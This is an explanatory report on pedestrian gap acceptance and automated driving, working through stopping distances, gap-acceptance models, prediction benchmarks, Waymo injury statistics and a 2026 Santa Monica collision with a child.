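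*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gap that a pedestrian accepts from the smallest time gap left while the pedestrian is in the vehicle's path. The median smallest gap was 2.84 s. A margin of that size may result from the pedestrian choosing a long gap or from the driver braking, and only the first is gap acceptance.

### A short gap in front of a car that brakes

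A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before it reacts plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 4.2 m before braking and 6.9 m while braking, so it needs 11.1 m to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in 1.3 s, so it can stop before the crossing line if it is more than 1.3 s away when the pedestrian steps out.

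A pedestrian who accepts a 2 s gap and starts 0.5 s late steps out when the car is 1.5 s away. If the car kept its speed, it would hit them, with a safety margin of about −0.7 s measured to the side of the car. If it brakes as described, it stops 1.4 m short of them. Many short accepted gaps therefore need not end in a crash.

This protection disappears quickly as the time shrinks or the speed rises. With the same reaction and braking, the car reaches the crossing line at these speeds:

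| Time to arrival when the pedestrian steps out | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 1.5 s | Stops in time | 26 km/h |
| 1.25 s | 9 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 1 s | 19 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |

The reaction time starts when the car detects the pedestrian, which may be after the pedestrian's first step. If a parked van hides the pedestrian for one more second, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 19 m to stop instead of 11 m. A wet road or a heavy load increases the braking distance.

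In a closely spaced platoon, the gap may be shorter than the stopping distance. At 30 km/h, a spacing of 10 m gives a gap of 1.2 s, so the next vehicle cannot stop in time even if a pedestrian steps out the moment the gap opens. The vehicles behind it must also brake. They keep their spacing if they all receive the command at once and brake equally hard. But a loaded lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 1.7 m more to stop than one that brakes at 5 m/s², and a 0.1 s delay in relaying the command adds 0.8 m. With only a metre or two between vehicles, either could cause a collision within the platoon.

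The operator could limit every vehicle to the braking rate of the one with the weakest brakes, but the vehicle nearest the pedestrian would then take longer to stop. Wider spacing avoids this problem but makes crossing more tempting.

A human driver, who receives no command, may be following the last linked vehicle. In August 2026 in Denver, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that police cited the driver for following too closely. The pedestrian's gap was part of the cause, but a count of pedestrian collisions would not include this crash.

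### How errors grow at short gaps

Most experiments report the gap that half of people accept, while collisions come mainly from the few who accept much shorter ones. A modest error in the first can mean a large error in the second. Angulo and colleagues' 50 per cent points, 5.12 s on a real street and 7 s in a headset, show how large. Assume that both groups follow a logit in which each extra second of gap adds 1.5 to the score:

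share accepting 3 s on the street = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.5 × (5.12 − 3))) = 4.0 per cent

share accepting 3 s in the headset = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.5 × (7 − 3))) = 0.25 per cent

The 50 per cent points differ by a factor of 1.4, but the shares of people who accept a 3 s gap differ by a factor of 16. An engineer who relied on the headset value would expect 250 of every 100,000 pedestrians to step into that gap, but 4,000 would.

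The factor depends heavily on the assumed slope:

| Slope per second | Accept 3 s if half accept 5.12 s | Accept 3 s if half accept 7 s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.7% | 1.8% | 6 |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | 0.25% | 16 |
| 2.0 | 1.4% | 0.03% | 42 |

The meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues implies a slope of about 2. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) also reports a gap coefficient of 2.02, presumably per second. That model classified 92 per cent of decisions correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts behaviour at very short gaps. Few people accept such gaps, so a model can misclassify those who do and still be right about nearly every decision.

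The shape of the curve also matters. Suppose people's critical gaps were normally distributed, with an acceptance curve as steep at the 50 per cent point as the logit with a slope of 1.5. The shares accepting 3 s would then be 2.3 and 0.009 per cent, a factor of about 270 apart. Near the 50 per cent point, this curve and the logit are so alike that an ordinary experiment could not tell them apart.

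Neither curve allows for people who don't look. If one pedestrian in 500 steps out without seeing the car, the logit for the headset group underestimates the share who step out by 0.2 percentage points at every gap length. At a gap of 1.5 s, where the logit predicts 0.03 per cent, inattentive people would make up nearly nine tenths of those who step out. Gap-acceptance models may therefore not describe the behaviour of most people who step into the most dangerous gaps.

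### What an experiment without collisions can show

Researchers could skip the model and count collisions, but collisions are too rare for the number of trials in a typical experiment. Suppose an experiment has 900 independent crossings and no collisions. If the true rate were 1 in 300, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 1/300)^900 = 5 per cent

The experiment therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a collision rate of nearly 1 in 300 crossings. At a crossing with 1,000 pedestrians a day, that rate would mean about three collisions a day. Researchers would need about three million crossings without a collision to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

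Crossings by the same person are not independent, so observing no collisions among them puts a weaker limit on the collision rate than the same number of independent crossings would. The platoon experiment by Woodman and colleagues had 896 trials, but they came from 28 people who each answered 32 times. If 28 people made 32 real crossings each, with a correlation of 0.1 between crossings by the same person, the sample would give about as much information as 220 independent crossings. If there were no collisions, the collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 70.

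### How vehicles and simulations use pedestrian models

An automated vehicle's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, has to predict whether a person at the kerb will step out. A car travelling at 30 km/h with a reaction time of 0.5 s can stop gently, at 2 m/s², if it has 2.6 s of warning. With only 1.3 s, it has to brake at 5 m/s². A correct prediction can therefore replace a hard stop with a gentle one. However, if only 4 per cent of people accept the gap on offer, a car that slows down for everyone does so unnecessarily for the other 96 per cent.

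*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a method of this kind for other vehicles at junctions. The software estimates which gaps drivers will accept, predicts the next 10 s for different manoeuvres and compares how much time vehicles would lose in each. A prediction for 15 vehicles takes less than 3.5 milliseconds. The gap estimates were right 83.6 per cent of the time. That figure counts all errors equally, although predicting that a driver will wait when they go can lead to a crash, while the opposite error causes a delay of a few seconds.

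#### How accurate a model has to be

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model should be most accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect an encounter's outcome. They suggest identifying these by asking how far one could simplify each before encounters between people would end differently.

In the braking example, the effect of a timing error depends on how far away the car is. Suppose a model predicts a pedestrian's first step 0.1 s too early. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and is 3 s away, the error hardly matters, because the car can stop easily. If it is 1.3 s away, the actual step leaves the car 0.1 s less to brake than the model predicts, and the car reaches the crossing line at about 10 km/h instead of stopping there. A model that is accurate on average can therefore still fail in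 the narrow range of gaps where a small timing error affects whether the car stops in time.

Markkula and Dogar are particularly concerned about models in which people behave too well. In their example, if the drivers in a car-following model never react late or brake too hard, an automated vehicle that relies on the model will not be defensive enough. They suggest that the model may only need to include such rare extremes in realistic proportions, without the mental processes behind them. For the same reason, a planner needs data on how many people step out with 1.5 s left, but may not need to account for whether looming causes people to accept shorter gaps in front of faster cars.

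They also warn that a model learned from large amounts of data does not by itself show which aspects of behaviour matter. Someone still has to identify those aspects before judging whether the model is good enough.

#### Predictions at the last useful moment

Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, tested six models in the situations where errors are most dangerous. Their data came from human drivers who changed lanes, entered roundabouts or turned left across traffic, not from pedestrians.

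They took a prediction from each model at three times: when the gap opened, when it had shrunk to a fixed size, and just before the last moment at which the approaching vehicle could still brake safely. For the third, they set each model's alarm threshold low enough to catch every driver who went, then calculated the share of waiting drivers it still classified correctly. This is the share of unnecessary braking that the model could prevent without missing any driver who went.

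The models were tested separately on a random fifth of the data and on the fifth with the most surprising behaviour, such as accepting a very short gap or refusing a very long one. On the surprising cases, no model did much better than chance at the last moment when a prediction would still be useful. A logistic regression, the same kind of model as the binary logit, often did as well as or better than far more complex models.

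Few people accept a gap so late, which makes these cases hard to learn from. The lane-change data contained no such cases, and the roundabout data contained 33. Pedestrian data would probably have the same shortage. Pedestrians can also start or stop within a single step, so their last-moment decisions may be harder to predict than drivers'.

One possible remedy is to build psychological theory into the model, so that it depends less on examples. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, adapted a model in which drivers perceive imprecisely, accumulate evidence over time and guess what the other driver wants. On the most surprising cases, it was significantly better than logistic regression at predicting whether drivers would go in six of eight comparisons. It did not beat a leading machine-learning model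 on those cases, although that model had more detailed position data. These results are a reason to test perceptual models of pedestrians in the same way, but they do not show that such models would succeed.

#### Standards and simulated tests

A safety standard does not have to predict which gap a particular pedestrian will accept. Markkula and Dogar note that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a model of an attentive human driver as a benchmark. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 covers the limits that safety models assume for other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how fast a pedestrian might move, but lets the developer choose the values.

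Assumptions about when pedestrians will step out strongly affect how fast an automated car can drive. Suppose a car must be able to stop for anyone who might set off at 1.5 m/s from a point 1 m outside its path. The pedestrian enters the path after 0.67 s. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the car is certain to stop in time only if it drives at 6 km/h or less. For the car to pass people at the kerb at 30 km/h, its developer has to assume that they will not step out at the worst possible moment. Evidence about which gaps people refuse can support that assumption, but only if it covers very short gaps and people who aren't looking.

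In simulated tests, the choice of pedestrian model determines how hard the test is. According to Wang and colleagues, developers use models ranging from CARLA's built-in walkers to "suicidal" pedestrians meant to create dangerous situations. A suicidal pedestrian can reveal weaknesses in a vehicle's braking, but how often it is hit is not an estimate of collisions on real streets. A walker on a fixed path never hesitates, turns back or changes speed, so it may make the vehicle look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues' own more human-like pedestrian was also hit far more often than real people are.

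### When the traffic differs from the data

A gap-acceptance model can fit the pedestrians at one site and still predict poorly at another. In Khulna, Islam and colleagues measured critical gaps of 4.10 s at one site and 2.87 s at another. With a slope of 1.5 per second at both sites, a model fitted at the first would predict that 8 per cent of people accept a 2.5 s gap, while 36 per cent would accept it at the second. A vehicle using the first model at the second site would meet more than four times as many people in that gap as the model predicted.

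The sequence of gaps matters too. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* reports an experiment in which people accepted a 3 s gap 27.9 per cent of the time when it came fourth in the stream, 10.5 per cent when the fifth gap was also 3 s, and 8.1 per cent for the sixth. Part of the fall may be because bolder people had already crossed. A logit that contains only gap length and speed would predict the same share for all equal gaps, so its predictions for an evenly spaced platoon could be too high or too low by a factor of three. The paper's model, which accounts for the surrounding traffic, reproduced the pattern.

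A model fitted only to trials with a working external display cannot predict the mistakes that Kaleefathullah and colleagues saw pedestrians make when the display was wrong.

The vehicle's driving style may be the hardest condition to keep constant, because the planner that uses the model also changes how the vehicle drives. Suppose a company fits a model to pedestrians' behavior around cautious cars, finds that most people wait, and programs its cars to drive on more often. Pedestrians may become warier, and the model would then overestimate how many will step out. If the company instead makes its cars yield earlier, people may learn to step out sooner. In both cases, the company would have to collect new data after changing the software.

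Data from human-driven traffic can also mislead. When people accept short gaps because drivers usually slow down for them, a model fitted to the data includes the acceptance but not the reason for it. A simulation that puts these pedestrians in front of vehicles that keep their speed will produce collisions that would not have happened on the original street.

### Injury rates for a driverless fleet

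The best evidence on collisions comes from cars already in service. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
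|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The counts include every crash of each type, whoever was at fault. Pedestrian injury crashes occurred about once every 39 million miles, and Waymo marks the difference as statistically significant. If we treat the human figure as exact, the usual calculation for rare events gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.8 to 14.4 crashes around the seven observed, or a reduction of 84 to 97 per cent.

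The comparison group is ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, in passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo weights their crash rates by where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury figures because, by a national estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, human drivers would have had about 63 pedestrian crashes and Waymo's total would still be 89 per cent lower, so uncertainty about reporting cannot explain most of the difference.

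A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles. It found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer total includes those miles, so the two results are not independent. The company supplies the analysis, though other researchers can check the crash counts against reports the company must file with the federal regulator. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

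The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes fits the Denver case, since a car can do little about a driver who follows too closely. But the figure covers all rear-end crashes and does not show how many happened because a Waymo braked for a pedestrian.

#### Why the rate says little about gaps

A crash rate per mile combines the effects of everything from how many pedestrians the cars meet to how hard the cars brake. Suppose pedestrians stepped into short gaps in front of Waymo cars twice as often as in front of human-driven ones. The injury rate could still be 93 per cent lower for Waymo if each of those crossings were 96.5 per cent less likely to end in an injury. It could also be 93 per cent lower if pedestrians behaved the same way around both. The rate is strong evidence that the whole system injures fewer pedestrians, but it cannot show whether pedestrians accept shorter gaps.

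Researchers also could not quickly detect a change in behaviour from the rate. If pedestrians grew bolder and the number of injury crashes doubled from 7 to 14 over the next 271 million miles, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

Some crashes involve no gap judgement in front of the automated car. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

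### The collision in Santa Monica

A gap-acceptance model would not account for an obstruction like the one present when a Waymo hit a student near a school in January 2026. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the nine-year-old emerged from a queue of vehicles, and a large SUV in that queue stood between her and the Waymo, which was coming the other way.

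Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge. If the car reacted in 0.5 s and braked at 5 m/s² from 17 to 6 mph, she came into view about 9 m ahead, or 1.2 s away at the car's original speed. She approached from the car's left and it struck her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it.

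A data analyst could record this as an accepted gap of 1.2 s. A logit model with a 50 per cent point of 5.12 s and a slope of 1.5 gives a probability of about 1 in 360 that a pedestrian would accept such a gap. But the SUV probably hid the car from her too, in which case she didn't judge a gap at all. The model also needs a visible pedestrian at the kerb, so it couldn't have made a prediction until she appeared, and by then the car had to brake whatever the model predicted. Most of the data behind such models come from adults.

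In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, announced an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school, the time of day and a queue that could hide a child. These warning signs were reasons to drive more slowly before anyone was in sight.

The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 m earlier. If she had appeared at the same distance in front of a car doing 15 mph, with the same reaction time and braking, it would have stopped before reaching her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6 mph (15² = 225, while 17² − 6² = 253).
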